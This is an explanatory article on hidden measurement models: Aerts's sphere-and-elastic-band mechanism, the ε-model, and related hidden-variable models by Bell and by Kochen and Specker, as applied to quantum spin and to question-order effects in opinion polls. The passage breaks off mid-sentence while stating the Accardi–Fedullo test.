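# Hidden measurement models: how classical sphere models represent answers that depend on the question

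## Answers made by asking, and two kinds of ignorance

A hidden measurement model is a mathematical account of why the same question, put to similar people or objects, brings different answers. It treats an answer as the product of an interaction between the question and the person or thing being asked. Many slightly different interactions are possible, and each would lead to one definite answer. The model's probabilities come from not knowing which interaction will occur. Diederik Aerts introduced the idea in *A possible explanation for the probabilities of quantum mechanics* (1986) to account for the statistics of quantum physics. He and his colleagues in Brussels later applied it to opinion polls and other human decisions. The standard illustration is a mechanical model with a point on a sphere and an elastic band that breaks at an unpredictable place.

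Suppose a pollster asks whether soft drugs should be legal. *Towards a quantum evolutionary scheme*, by Aerts, Czachor and D'Hooghe, sorts the respondents into people who were in favour before the interview, people who were against, and people who had no view and form one while they answer. The pollster records the existing opinions of the first two groups, but the surroundings or the way the pollster conducts the survey may influence what the third group says. In *Quantum Structures*, Aerts (1995) gives a similar example about nuclear energy, with hypothetical figures in which 15% of people have a settled "yes", 15% have a settled "no", and 70% decide during the interview. If half of all respondents end up saying "yes", then 35 of those 50 percentage points are opinions that did not exist when the interview began.

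Pollsters usually offer undecided people a "don't know" box. Aerts, Czachor and D'Hooghe argue that ticking this box is itself an answer. Some respondents would have fitted none of the three boxes before the survey, and they settle on one, perhaps "don't know", only during it. The box probably reduces the number of people whose answers the interview creates, but it may not reduce that number to zero.

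On a completed form, a "yes" created by the question looks the same as a "yes" that was there all along, but the difference may show in what the person says next. Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo (2024), in *From Quantum Cognition to Conceptuality Interpretation I*, recall an example that one of them often used in the 1990s. An adult asks a child, "Are you hungry?", and the child says no. The adult then asks if the child would like some chocolate, and the child says yes. When the adult asks about hunger again, the child says yes, because the question about chocolate has changed the child's state.

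### Two probability models

Ordinary statistics rests on the axioms that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. A Kolmogorov model has one sample space, a set of points that each represent a complete possible case. For a poll, each point would be a type of respondent with an answer to every question, and the probability of "yes" to a question is the total probability of the types that answer "yes" to it. Busemeyer and Bruza, in *Quantum Models of Cognition and Decision*, illustrate this classical account with a juror who at every moment leans either towards "guilty" or towards "not guilty". The prosecutor can only guess which, and when the judge asks for a verdict, the juror reports the leaning they had just before.

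The Hilbert-space model, which comes from quantum mechanics, starts from a state that does not fix the answers in advance. The state is an arrow of length one in a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that can have many dimensions and complex coordinates. For one yes-no question, a flat drawing with two perpendicular axes, one for "yes" and one for "no", is enough. A perpendicular dropped from the arrow's tip to the "yes" axis marks the end of the arrow's projection onto that axis. By the Born rule, the squared length of this projection is the probability of "yes". An arrow at 30 degrees to the "yes" axis gives cos² 30° = 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no".

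The answer then changes the state. *On the Foundations of the Brussels Operational-Realistic Approach to Cognition* (Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo, 2018) uses the example of a poll question on whether the American politician Al Gore is honest and trustworthy. If ψ is the state before the question and P is the projection onto the "yes" axis, the probability of "yes" is ‖Pψ‖², and after a "yes" the new state is Pψ/‖Pψ‖, an arrow that lies along the axis. Asking the same question again immediately gives "yes" with certainty. A different question has its own pair of axes, at some angle to the first pair, so an arrow that lies along an axis of one question usually lies between the axes of another.

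The change of state resembles an update of what the pollster knows, but the two differ when more questions follow. When two dice are rolled, the chance that they sum to more than 5 is 26/36. Once someone sees that the first die shows 4, the chance rises to 30/36, though the dice haven't changed. Busemeyer and Bruza grant that the new quantum state is, in this sense, a state conditioned on the answer. In a Kolmogorov model, an answer tells the pollster more about which respondent they are talking to and leaves the respondent's other answers as they were, whereas in a Hilbert-space model it changes the respondent's state and, with it, the chances of later answers.

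### Ignorance of the state and ignorance of the interaction

*A Case for Applying an Abstracted Quantum Formalism to Cognition* (Aerts, Broekaert and Gabora, 2003) gives a scheme general enough to cover both models. It describes an entity, which may be a particle, a person or a concept, by a triple (Σ, M, μ). The set Σ contains the entity's possible states, and the set M contains the contexts that can act on it, including questions. The function μ gives the probability μ(q, p, e) that context e changes state p into state q. Hilbert-space models are the special case in which states are arrows and μ follows the Born rule, so the probability of passing from arrow u to arrow v is |⟨u, v⟩|², the squared size of their inner product. In the flat drawing, this is the squared cosine of the angle between them.

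This scheme allows two kinds of ignorance. An observer who doesn't know which state the entity is in describes it with a probability distribution over Σ, which physicists call a mixed state. Even an observer who knows the state exactly may be unable to predict the answer, because they don't know how the question will act on the entity. Most laboratory frequencies reflect both kinds of ignorance.

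Aerts's 1995 paper gives an inequality that separates the two kinds of ignorance. The frequency of an answer must be at least the share of entities in states where that answer is certain, and at most the share in states where it is possible. In the nuclear energy example, "yes" is certain for 15% of people and possible for 85%, and the observed 50% lies in between. Aerts calls a question classical when the two shares are equal for every answer, so that the state settles the outcome for everyone except a group of zero weight. The frequency of "yes" is then the share of people who already held that opinion, and the only uncertainty is about who holds which opinion. In the example, the shares differ by 70 percentage points, which is the share of people whose state leaves their answer open.

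A pollster sees only the 50%, which is compatible with either kind of ignorance. Aerts, Broekaert and Gabora illustrate this with a die. In the usual description, the state is "the die is cast", with nothing said about how, and the context is the table it lands on. The ignorance is then about the state. But the die can also be described as lying in a cup on the table, which is a definite state. The context is then the table together with the person who picks up the cup, moves it around and throws the die, and the ignorance is about this context. Both descriptions give each face of a fair die a probability of one sixth.

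Repeated throws cannot distinguish the two kinds of ignorance. One state and one context yield a list of probabilities that add up to one, and any such list fits a Kolmogorov model with the outcomes as the sample space. Aerts, Broekaert and Gabora suspect that researchers were slow to notice non-classical structure in psychology because they divided complex situations into pieces with one state and one context each, found that standard probability worked for every piece, and did not check whether the pieces fitted back together. They cite a proof by Luigi Accardi and Aurelio Fedullo that, with two-outcome contexts, the quantum structure becomes visible only when there are at least three such contexts.

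An invented example shows why three questions are needed. Suppose the questions concern capitalism, soft drugs and nuclear energy, and half the population says "yes" to each when it comes first. In the flat drawing, the three "yes" axes are at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, in that order. By the Born rule, 75% of the people who have just said "yes" to capitalism then say "yes" to soft drugs, and 25% would say "yes" to nuclear energy if that question came next instead. Of the people who have just said "yes" to soft drugs, 25% then say "no" to nuclear energy.

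If every person had a fixed answer to all three questions, half of 75%, or 37.5% of the population, would have "yes" for both capitalism and soft drugs. Each of these people would also have an answer about nuclear energy. Those with a "yes" would belong to the group with "yes" for capitalism and nuclear energy, which is 12.5% of the population. Those with a "no" would belong to the group with "yes" for soft drugs and "no" for nuclear energy, which is another 12.5%. Together they could make up at most 25% of the population, which is less than the required 37.5%, so no such assignment exists. Fixed answers are possible if the form asks only about capitalism and soft drugs. All the numbers are reproduced if 37.5% of the population has "yes" for both, 37.5% has "no" for both, and 12.5% has each of the two mixed combinations.

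### The hidden measurement proposal

Physicists had long hoped to explain quantum probabilities as ignorance of the state. They wanted to add "hidden variables", further facts about a particle that would fix every outcome in advance, but a series of theorems is an obstacle to most versions. In 1986, Aerts left the quantum state as it is and attached the hidden variables to its interaction with the measuring apparatus, as Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014) describe in *The extended Bloch representation of quantum mechanics and the hidden-measurement solution*. In his 1986 paper, he showed that a lack of knowledge about measurements gives rise to a non-classical probability calculus, and constructed a macroscopic system with the same probabilities as the spin of a spin-1/2 particle, the simplest quantum system with two outcomes.

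In *The hidden measurement formalism*, Aerts (1998) reduces the proposal to two conditions, both of which are needed. The measurement must change the state of the system, and there must be a lack of knowledge about what happens during the measurement. If a question changed every respondent in a known way, the respondent's state would fully determine the answer. If the question changed nothing and the pollster misheard some replies, the result would be ordinary recording error. When both conditions hold, what looks like one question is a random choice from a collection of deterministic questions, which are the hidden measurements.

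Coecke, in *Classical Representations for Quantum-like Systems through an Axiomatics for Context Dependence*, writes this out in general form. Besides the states p of the entity there are states λ of the measurement context, and the two together fix the outcome. Each λ is thus a rule φ_λ that assigns one outcome to every p. Chance comes in through a probability distribution over λ:

Probability of "yes" in state p = total weight of all λ for which φ_λ(p) = "yes".

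Sven Aerts uses a similar rule in *The Born rule from a consistency requirement on hidden measurements*. The rule maps a state of the entity and a state of the apparatus to an outcome, and allows for ignorance about either state or both.

Coecke proves that every system of states and measurements, quantum or otherwise, has at least one such model, in which λ is a number between 0 and 1. For a yes-no question, the model draws λ at random from that interval and gives the answer "yes" when λ is smaller than the desired probability of "yes". So the existence of a hidden measurement model for a set of poll results is not evidence about how the respondents reached their answers. A particular model deserves credit only if its states and its distribution of λ are simple, have an independent justification, or also work for questions that weren't used to fit the model.

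Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi insist that this "ignorance" comes from fluctuations in the experimental context, not from a subjective shortcoming of the experimenter. The experimenter cannot alter the protocol to suppress these fluctuations without departing from the definition of the measured quantity. This is a strong claim about the physics of spin measurements, but it holds more loosely for polls. A pollster can train interviewers and fix the wording, though past some point it may no longer be the same question.

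### "Quantum-like" and "classical"

The first application to psychology was *Applications of quantum statistics in psychological studies of decision processes* (Aerts and Aerts, 1995), which argued that classical probability theory could not build the role of the observer into statistics. Researchers in the wider field, now called quantum cognition or quantum-like modelling, claim that the mathematics of quantum theory describes some human judgments better than Kolmogorov models do, especially judgments that depend on which questions people answer and in what order. This claim does not require quantum processes in the brain. Busemeyer and Bruza compare the use of quantum mathematics in psychology to that of diffusion models, which scientists developed to describe the jostling of molecules and later applied to finance and epidemics. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light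 of quantum measurement theory* (2025) argues that modelling cognition calls for a class of quantum measurements that physicists hardly use.

These models also cover less than one might expect. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) illustrates the limit with a player who must guess whether an opponent will cooperate or defect. The quantum-like model describes what happens when someone asks the player for a prediction, without assuming that the player already had a settled one. The paper's own classical model describes the decision process whether or not anyone asks.

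Researchers who use the same mathematics disagree about what its probabilities represent. For Busemeyer and Bruza, the undecided juror's uncertainty is "ontic": no verdict exists before the judge asks, and further information cannot always remove the uncertainty. Aerts concluded in 1995 that quantum probabilities are epistemic, meaning that they reflect missing knowledge, and are compatible with a fully deterministic world. Neither position assumes that the juror already holds a hidden verdict. They differ over whether complete knowledge of the juror and of the moment of asking would be enough to predict the answer. Verdict frequencies alone cannot settle this, because by Coecke's theorem a deterministic model can always account for them.

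Researchers also differ over whose state the arrow represents. Most take it to be the state of a person's mind. The Brussels group came to treat it as the state of the concept or situation under discussion, with the participant as the measuring apparatus. Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo concede that the choice is to some extent philosophical. For a poll, it is usually easier to think of the arrow as the respondent's state, as Aerts did in 1995.

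A hidden measurement model is "classical" in a limited sense. We can picture its mechanism and, in the simplest case, build it. Each run is deterministic, and the probabilities reflect only our ignorance of which run will occur. *Hidden measurements, hidden variables and the volume representation of transition probabilities* goes further and treats the approach as a way to understand quantum mechanics within classical probability theory. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi are more cautious and deny that they are trying to bring classical physics back.

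Both descriptions can be correct if one keeps track of what the sample space contains. A Kolmogorov model can list, for every respondent, which hidden measurement would occur for each possible first question, and therefore which answer the respondent would give. The model cannot, in general, use the same list for the answer to a second question, because the first question has changed the respondent's state.

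## The sphere and the elastic band: one question with two answers

In the simplest hidden measurement model, a particle sits on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and its position is the state. A yes-no question is an elastic band of length 2 that runs through the centre of the sphere, from a "yes" end on the surface to a "no" end on the opposite side. Questions on different subjects have bands that point in different directions.

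Let θ be the angle, seen from the centre, between the particle and the "yes" end. In the machine that Aerts presented in 1995, asking the question sets off these steps:

1. The particle falls onto the band along a line perpendicular to it, and sticks. With positions on the band running from −1 at the "no" end to +1 at the "yes" end, it lands at x = cos θ.
2. The band breaks at an unpredictable point λ.
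3. The two pieces contract towards the ends that hold them, and one of them takes the particle along.
4. The end where the particle arrives is the answer, and it is also the new state.

Only the second step is random. For a given λ, the whole process is deterministic, so each possible breaking point is one hidden measurement.

The particle always moves away from the break, so the answer is "yes" only if the breaking point λ is less than the particle's position x. For example, if the particle has landed at x = 0.5 and the band breaks at 0.2, the particle is on the piece attached to the "yes" end, and the answer is "yes". If the band breaks at 0.8, the particle is on the piece attached to the "no" end, and the answer is "no". A break exactly at x would leave the outcome open, but this has probability zero if the breaking points have a continuous distribution.

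One sentence in *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2015) reverses this inequality, saying that the particle goes to "yes" when x < λ. The paper's probability formula is right, and so is the caption to its drawing, in which a break between the particle and the "yes" end leads to "no". The reversed inequality also fails for a particle already at the "yes" end, where x = 1. No break could lie beyond that point, so "yes" would be impossible when it should be certain.

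### From two lengths to the Born rule

Now let the band be uniform, so that the chance of a break in any stretch is proportional to the length of that stretch. The breaks that give "yes" lie between −1 and cos θ, a stretch of length 1 + cos θ. The remaining length, 1 − cos θ, gives "no". Dividing each by the total length of 2 gives

P(yes) = (1 + cos θ)/2 = cos²(θ/2)

P(no) = (1 − cos θ)/2 = sin²(θ/2)

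The squared forms follow from the identity cos θ = 2cos²(θ/2) − 1. At θ = 60° the particle lands at 0.5, with 1.5 units of band below it and 0.5 above, so the probabilities are 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no". At 90° it lands in the centre, and each answer has a probability of 0.5.

These are the probabilities of a spin measurement on a spin-1/2 particle such as an electron. In a Stern–Gerlach experiment, a magnet deflects each particle either up or down. If the particle's spin direction makes an angle θ with the axis of the magnet, and φ is its longitude around that axis, Aerts writes the quantum state as

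ψ = (e^(−iφ/2) cos(θ/2), e^(iφ/2) sin(θ/2))

The Born rule gives the probability of "up" as the squared size of the first component. The exponential factor has size 1 and drops out, which leaves cos²(θ/2). On the sphere, the longitude makes no difference because all points on the same circle of latitude fall to the same place on the band.

Physicists already used this sphere, called the Bloch sphere, to map the states of any two-state quantum system, or qubit. In *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization*, Aerts and Aerts Arguëlles (2022) describe the elastic as an extension that adds the measurement itself to the map. Angles on the sphere are twice those in the flat drawing of arrows and axes. The "yes" and "no" axes, which were perpendicular in the drawing, become points 180 degrees apart on the sphere, and the arrow at 30 degrees that gave a probability of 0.75 becomes a particle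 at 60 degrees.

The doubling lets the machine reproduce the invented poll about capitalism, soft drugs and nuclear energy. The three "yes" ends lie on the equator at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and the particle starts at the north pole, 90 degrees from each of them. Half of the respondents therefore say "yes" to whichever question comes first. A "yes" moves the particle to that question's "yes" end. The other "yes" ends are then 60 or 120 degrees away, so the chance of a "yes" to the next question is 75% or 25%, as in the flat drawing. The machine can produce these figures, which fixed answers cannot produce, because the questions move the particle.

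Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Are quantum measurements universal?*, identifies the ordinary length of the band and the perpendicular landing of the particle as the derivation's two geometric ingredients besides the uniform band. The landing strongly affects the probabilities. If the particle's position on the band were instead proportional to the angle, from +1 at 0° to −1 at 180°, a uniform band would give "yes" with probability 1 − θ/180°, or 0.67 at 60 degrees in place of 0.75. The machine is therefore a classical process that follows the Born rule, but the rule comes from a geometry that already contains the cosine. That geometry is part of established physics for a spin, but for an opinion it is an assumption that the fit to data has to justify.

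### Asking again

After a "yes", the particle is at the "yes" end of the band, at position 1. If the same question is asked again immediately, a new band runs along the same diameter. The entire band lies below the particle, so wherever it breaks, the answer is "yes". After a "no", the particle is at −1, and any break leaves it there. The answer therefore repeats whether or not the band is uniform.

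Physicists call measurements with this property measurements of the first kind. Many real measurements lack it. A photodetector, as Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi point out, absorbs the photons it counts and leaves the field empty whatever the count was. The property is plausible for opinion polls, because someone who has just said that a politician is honest will usually say so again a moment later. In the sphere model, the answer is certain to repeat only if no other question is asked in between. A different question would move the particle to one end of another band, and either answer to the first question would then be possible again.

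With a uniform band, the particle's answer is certain only if it starts at one of the band's two ends. Aerts considers particles scattered at random over the whole surface. Half of them end at "yes", but the share for which "yes" was certain beforehand is zero, and the share for which it was possible is one. The inequality between certain and possible answers, which separated settled from unsettled opinions in the nuclear energy example, is therefore as loose as it can be.

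### Bands that do not break uniformly

A real band might have weak spots. To cover such cases, let ρ(x) be a probability density over the points where the band can break. "Yes" still requires a break below the particle, so its probability is the total density between the "no" end and the landing point:

P(yes) = ∫ ρ(x) dx, taken from −1 to cos θ

The uniform band has ρ = 1/2 everywhere, which gives back (1 + cos θ)/2.

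Sassoli de Bianchi reads the integral as a cumulative distribution function. If F(x) is the probability that the band breaks at or below x, then P(yes) = F(cos θ). A single curve, rising from 0 at the "no" end to 1 at the "yes" end, therefore describes how a question behaves across all possible states. For the uniform band, the curve is the straight line F(x) = (1 + x)/2. Where the band is weak, the curve is steep, and a small change of state there changes P(yes) a lot. Where the band cannot break, the curve is flat, which is how partly breakable bands produce states with a settled answer.

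In an invented example, the band becomes weaker towards the "yes" end, with density ρ(x) = (1 + x)/2 and cumulative function F(x) = (1 + x)²/4. A particle at 60 degrees then ends at "yes" with probability 0.5625, compared with 0.75 on the uniform band. The probability is lower because the band is more likely to break between the particle and the "yes" end, which pulls the particle to "no".

The formula also covers two extreme cases. If the band can break only at one known point x₀, the answer is fully predictable from the state. It is "yes" when the particle lands above x₀ and "no" when it lands below. If the band can break only at its two ends, the probability of "yes" is the fixed probability that it breaks at the "no" end, wherever between the ends the particle lands. The state is therefore irrelevant unless the particle is already at one end. Sassoli de Bianchi calls this a "solipsistic"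 measurement.

A single frequency is not enough to identify the band. A result of 75% "yes" fits a uniform band with the particle at 60 degrees, but also the band that is weaker towards "yes" with the particle at about 43 degrees. To tell the two bands apart, an experimenter would have to prepare many different states, put the same question to each, and trace out the curve. This works only if the same density ρ applies to every state. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi allow ρ to depend on the state as well, and without further restrictions the model can then fit any set of frequencies for one question. When ρ is fixed, the model rules out a probability of "yes" that falls as the particle starts closer to the "yes" end.

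### The models of Bell and of Kochen and Specker

Two older models yield the same probabilities as the uniform band, and both came out of a dispute over whether hidden variables were possible. The mathematician John von Neumann had published a proof in 1932 that they were not. Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, identified the proof's weak point as an assumption about sums. In quantum theory, the average of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their averages, and von Neumann required the same of each hidden state, in which every quantity has one definite value. Spin values cannot meet this requirement. In suitable units, the spin along either of two perpendicular axes is +1 or −1, while the quantity that quantum theory treats as their sum has the values +√2 and −√2, which no sum of two such values can equal. Bell replied that measuring the sum takes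 a third experiment, with the magnet at another angle, so the three individual results need not add up.

Bell backed this up with an example. Besides the quantum state, each particle has a hidden number λ, drawn uniformly from the interval between −1/2 and 1/2. For angles θ below 90 degrees, the result is "up" when λ is greater than −(cos θ)/2. That part of the interval has length (1 + cos θ)/2, which is the probability given by the Born rule. If an elastic band breaks at −2λ, Bell's condition for "up" is that the break lies below cos θ. *Is the quantum state real?* (2014), a review of such models, presents a tidier version in which λ lies between 0 and 1 and each outcome has a stretch of that interval as long as its probability. Coecke's general construction works the same way for a yes-no question.

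The physicist David Mermin later gave Bell's model a more visual form, in which the hidden variable is a second arrow, equally likely to point in any direction. *Can the present be the average of the future?* (Gedik, 2026) writes the state as **m**, the hidden arrow as **n** and the direction of the "yes" end as **a**. The answer is "yes" when **m**·**a** + **n**·**a** > 0. The first term is cos θ. The second is the height of the hidden arrow's tip along the axis, which is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 because the surface area of a slice of a sphere is proportional to its thickness. This is therefore the band's rule again, with −**n**·**a** as the breaking point.

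Kochen and Specker's 1967 model puts all of the chance into the state and none into the measurement. The particle has a hidden point on the sphere, and the answer is "yes" if this point lies in the hemisphere centred on the "yes" end. In this model, the quantum state is only a distribution of possible hidden points over the hemisphere centred on the state's direction, with a density proportional to the cosine of the angle from that direction. Kochen and Specker required the density to be continuous, to depend only on this angle, to have the same shape for every state and to vanish beyond 90 degrees, and they showed that only one density meets these conditions.

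This density gives the right numbers because the hidden points, seen from directly above, fill a disc evenly. For θ below 90 degrees, the points that give "yes" cover half of the disc plus half of an ellipse whose short half-axis is cos θ, which is a fraction (1 + cos θ)/2 of the disc. At 60 degrees, the half-disc contributes 0.5 and the half-ellipse 0.25, for a total of 0.75.

Harrigan and Spekkens (2007), in *Einstein, incompleteness, and the epistemic view of quantum states*, found that the Kochen–Specker model is Bell's with one variable removed. In Mermin's form of Bell's model, the answer depends only on the sum of the state arrow and the hidden arrow. Keeping only the direction of this sum gives exactly the distribution that Kochen and Specker derived. The models agree because the band and Bell's model compare a uniform random number with cos θ, and the Kochen–Specker model does the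 same after the random arrow has been merged into the state.

The models differ in where they place the randomness. Bell attached λ to the particle and gave it no physical meaning. According to *Ontological models and the interpretation of contextuality* (2007), quantum statistics in the Kochen–Specker model come solely from not knowing which underlying state was prepared. Gedik takes the hidden arrow to be a second quantum state that travels backwards in time. *Hidden measurements, hidden variables and the volume representation of transition probabilities* also uses a random point on the sphere, but assigns it to the measuring device, and its two-outcome model is equivalent to the elastic band. All these models give the same frequencies, so an experimenter cannot tell from the frequencies which account is true.

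The model escapes the theorems against hidden variables because the breaking point belongs to the interaction, not to the measured entity, as Aerts and Aerts Arguëlles stress. This is no special advantage for a two-state system, because the sounder theorems that came after von Neumann's, including the one for which Kochen and Specker are best known, apply only in three or more dimensions. In two dimensions, Bell's model works with λ inside the particle. Bell offered it as a counterexample to the suggestion, which he found in David Bohm's work, that hidden variables had to be partly in the apparatus.

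The band has an advantage when a second question follows. Bell acknowledged that a complete theory would have to describe what happens to the hidden variables during a measurement, but he did not provide that description. A Kochen–Specker point fixes the answers to all questions at once, so if it stayed in place, it would lead to the same contradiction as the respondents with three fixed answers. The measurement therefore has to move the point to a new random place around the answer just given. In the sphere model, the pull of the band already changes the state, and the next band has its own breaking point.

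### What the parts stand for in a decision

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi offer a psychological counterpart for each step. The particle settling on the band corresponds to a mental equilibrium that forms between the starting state and the two competing answers when someone hears a question. The break corresponds to an unpredictable disturbance that upsets this equilibrium, and the contraction corresponds to the quick, irreversible slide into one answer. The band's direction represents the question with its two answers, and the breaking density represents a person's way of choosing between them. They call the general version, in which bands may break non-uniformly, the general tension-reduction (GTR) model.

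The disagreement over whose state the model describes also applies to the particle. On the usual reading, the particle's position is the person's state of belief, so Busemeyer and Bruza's undecided juror is a particle somewhere between "guilty" and "not guilty", and a convinced juror is one at either end. On this reading, people differ because they start from different points. The standard quantum formalism has only uniform bands, so people who start from the same point have the same probability of choosing each answer.

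Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi reject this reading. They discuss a 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then asked the same about Al Gore. In their view, the particle represents the concept of honesty, and the band represents the respondent's mind. The concept starts in a neutral state that is the same for every respondent, just as the words of an article are the same for all its readers. The first question asks which of two statements, "Clinton is honest" or "Clinton is not honest", represents the concept better. After a "yes", the concept is in the state "Clinton is honest", and the question about Gore acts on that state. The respondent's beliefs reside in memory and affect the answer by changing how the band breaks.

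For a single question, the two readings are interchangeable. If a poll covers two equally large groups, one with a 90% chance of saying "yes" and the other with a 60% chance, it records 75% "yes". On the belief reading, all bands are uniform and the groups land at different points, 0.8 and 0.2. On the Brussels reading, everyone lands at the same point, say 0.5, but the groups have different bands. One group's band has a 90% chance of breaking below that point, and the other's has a 60% chance.

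The belief reading and the Brussels reading differ when a second question follows. On the belief reading, everyone who said "yes" is now at the same point and faces the same uniform band, so on a single sphere it no longer matters which group they came from. On the Brussels reading, the groups may still answer the second question differently, because their ways of choosing still differ. Pooled results from people with different starting points and uniform bands still obey the Hilbert-space model, including its predictions for pairs of questions, but pooled results from people with different bands may not. If poll data violate those predictions, differences between respondents can therefore explain the violation on the Brussels reading, but not on the belief reading in its standard form.

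Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that psychology has an advantage over physics because the hidden measurements of a spin experiment are a conjecture, whereas survey participants, who each respond in their own way, can be observed. But the fact that participants differ does not show that the difference belongs in the band. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi concede that measuring one person's breaking density would be almost impossible, since it would require asking the same question many times from different starting conditions while preventing the person from remembering earlier answers.

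As a substitute, they suggest asking people how true the statement "Clinton is honest" is on a scale from 1 to 100. They expect most ratings to fall between the extremes, and infer that the choice of "yes" or "no" is probably indeterministic too. The inference is weak. A person who rates the statement at 70 might say "yes" every time because 70 is more than half.

The Brussels reading also requires rewording the question. A respondent who has followed the news about Clinton is presumably judging Clinton rather than looking for the best illustration of honesty. The belief reading stays closer to what the pollster asked, but it cannot represent two people who hold the same view of Clinton and still differ in how readily they say "yes".

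## Bands that break only in part: between classical and quantum statistics

With the uniform band, a particle's answer is certain only if the particle starts exactly at an end. The model can therefore hardly represent people like the 30% in the nuclear energy example who made up their minds before the interview. To include them, Aerts uses a band whose outer parts cannot break. A particle can then start at some distance from an end and still be sure to arrive there.

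This version is called the ε-model. The band breaks uniformly between d − ε and d + ε, and nowhere else. The number ε, between 0 and 1, is half the length of the breakable stretch, and d is the position of its centre. Since the stretch must fit on the band, d lies between −1 + ε and 1 − ε. As before, the particle lands at cos θ and goes to "yes" if the break is below it, which gives three cases:

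- If cos θ ≤ d − ε, every possible break is above the particle, and P(yes) = 0.
- If d − ε < cos θ < d + ε, the breaks that give "yes" cover a length of cos θ − d + ε out of 2ε, so P(yes) = (1 + (cos θ − d)/ε)/2.
- If cos θ ≥ d + ε, every possible break is below the particle, and P(yes) = 1.

When d = 0 and ε = √2/2 (about 0.71), a particle at 60 degrees lands at 0.5 and ends at "yes" with probability 0.85, compared with 0.75 on the uniform band. A particle at 45 degrees or less always ends at "yes".

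At ε = 1 the breakable stretch fills the band, d must be 0, and the middle case becomes the Born rule, (1 + cos θ)/2. At ε = 0 the band can break only at d, so the state fixes the answer in advance unless the particle lands exactly on d, a case that Aerts, Broekaert and Gabora compare to an object in unstable equilibrium. They place physical measurements at ε = 1 and expect human opinions to lie between 0 and 1, where the question influences some answers but not all.

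A single frequency is not enough to determine ε, since a uniform band can produce the same frequency from another starting point. *The Unreasonable Success of Quantum Probability I* (2014) points out that it takes several questions to produce differences that a change of starting point cannot account for.

### Settled and open answers

Aerts's inequality compares the states in which an answer is certain with those in which it is possible. In the ε-model, "yes" is certain when cos θ ≥ d + ε. These states form a cap on the sphere, centred on the "yes" end. "Yes" is possible when cos θ > d − ε, and these states form a larger cap around the same point. The ring between the two caps represents the people whose answer is open.

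In any population, the observed frequency of "yes" must lie between the shares of people in the two caps. If the population is spread evenly over the sphere, these quantities are:

Share for whom "yes" is certain = (1 − d − ε)/2

Observed frequency of "yes" = (1 − d)/2

Share for whom "yes" is possible = (1 − d + ε)/2

The bounds differ by exactly ε, so ε is the share of people whose answer is open. At ε = 0 the bounds meet at (1 − d)/2, and the frequency of "yes" is the frequency of an existing opinion. At ε = 1 the bounds are 0 and 1, as on the uniform band. With d = 0 and ε = √2/2, the bounds are 14.6% and 85.4%, rounded to 15% and 85% in the nuclear energy example.

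### The three-question poll

Aerts and his co-author Sven Aerts used this band for a poll with three questions: whether the respondent favours nuclear energy, whether legalising soft drugs would be a good idea, and whether capitalism is better than social democracy. Each question has the same shares as in the nuclear energy example, so 70% of people form their answer during the interview. Aerts and Aerts knew of no model other than the ε-model that could handle situations between quantum and classical statistics.

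Aerts states that he chose the shares so that the probabilities would fit the ε-model at ε = √2/2. The poll is an invented example of such statistics, not evidence that any real population has them.

The three bands lie in one plane, with the "yes" ends for capitalism, soft drugs and nuclear energy at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Aerts writes that each pair is 120 degrees apart, but the probabilities in his proof match the angles given here. Each settled answer corresponds to a cap extending 45 degrees from its end of the band, so neighbouring caps overlap. Aerts's drawing divides the sphere into 13 regions. In one region, people firmly support nuclear energy and are open on the other two questions. In another, they have a settled "yes" for both soft drugs and capitalism. If the population is spread evenly over the sphere, about 33% are open on all three questions, 46% are settled on one, 21% on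 two and none on all three.

The proof concerns conditional probabilities, which Aerts defines in an unusual way. Suppose the pollster could pick out the people who would be certain to say "yes" to capitalism if asked, and asked them about soft drugs instead. The share of these people who say "yes" is the conditional probability of "yes" to soft drugs given "yes" to capitalism. In the model, it is the average of P(yes) over all positions in the cap around the "yes" end for capitalism.

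For ends 60 degrees apart, this average is 0.78, because about 24% of the selected people have a settled "yes" to soft drugs and another 54% form a "yes" when the pollster asks. For ends 120 degrees apart, the average is 0.22. So 78% of the settled supporters of capitalism say "yes" to soft drugs, and 22% say "yes" to nuclear energy. Of the settled supporters of soft drugs, 78% say "yes" to nuclear energy and 22% say "no".

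### Ruling out both models

Suppose first that a Kolmogorov model exists, in which every respondent has one answer to each question. In Aerts's example, half the population answers "yes" to capitalism and half answers "yes" to soft drugs. The people who answer "yes" to both make up half of 78%, or 39% of the population. They would all have to fall within two groups, one for each answer on nuclear energy, but these groups are only 11% each, or 22% together. The same contradiction arose in the invented poll with fixed answers.

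The argument relies only on the figures and Bayes' formula, by which the probability of A given B is the share with both A and B divided by the share with B. *Wigner's inequality for conditional probabilities and nonexistence of a realistic model* makes the same point about its own inequality, which quantum probabilities also violate.

The Hilbert-space model fails for a different reason. Its probabilities are the squared sizes of inner products, called amplitudes. The amplitude between "yes" to capitalism and "no" to soft drugs must equal the sum of two terms, one that passes through "yes" to nuclear energy and one that passes through "no". The poll's probabilities fix the sizes of these terms at 0.22 and 0.78. The terms are complex numbers and can partly cancel, but their sum must have a size of at least 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56, and the required amplitude has a size of only √0.22, or about 0.47.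 Aerts reaches the same contradiction by solving for the cosine of the angle between the two terms and getting −1.27, which is impossible because a cosine cannot be below −1.

This failure is visible on the sphere. On a uniform band, a probability of 0.78 requires two "yes" ends to be 56 degrees apart, and a probability of 0.22 requires 124 degrees. The "yes" ends for capitalism and soft drugs are 56 degrees apart, as are those for soft drugs and nuclear energy. The ends for capitalism and nuclear energy can therefore be at most 112 degrees apart, which is less than the required 124.

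Both arguments are cases of a general test that Luigi Accardi and Aniello Fedullo published in 1982. Aerts, Aerts and colleagues (1999), in *Classical and Quantum Probability in the ε-Model*, give it in a convenient form. Let p, q and r be the conditional probabilities of "yes" for the three pairs of questions. Provided the probabilities are symmetric, in a sense explained below, a Kolmogorov model exists exactly when

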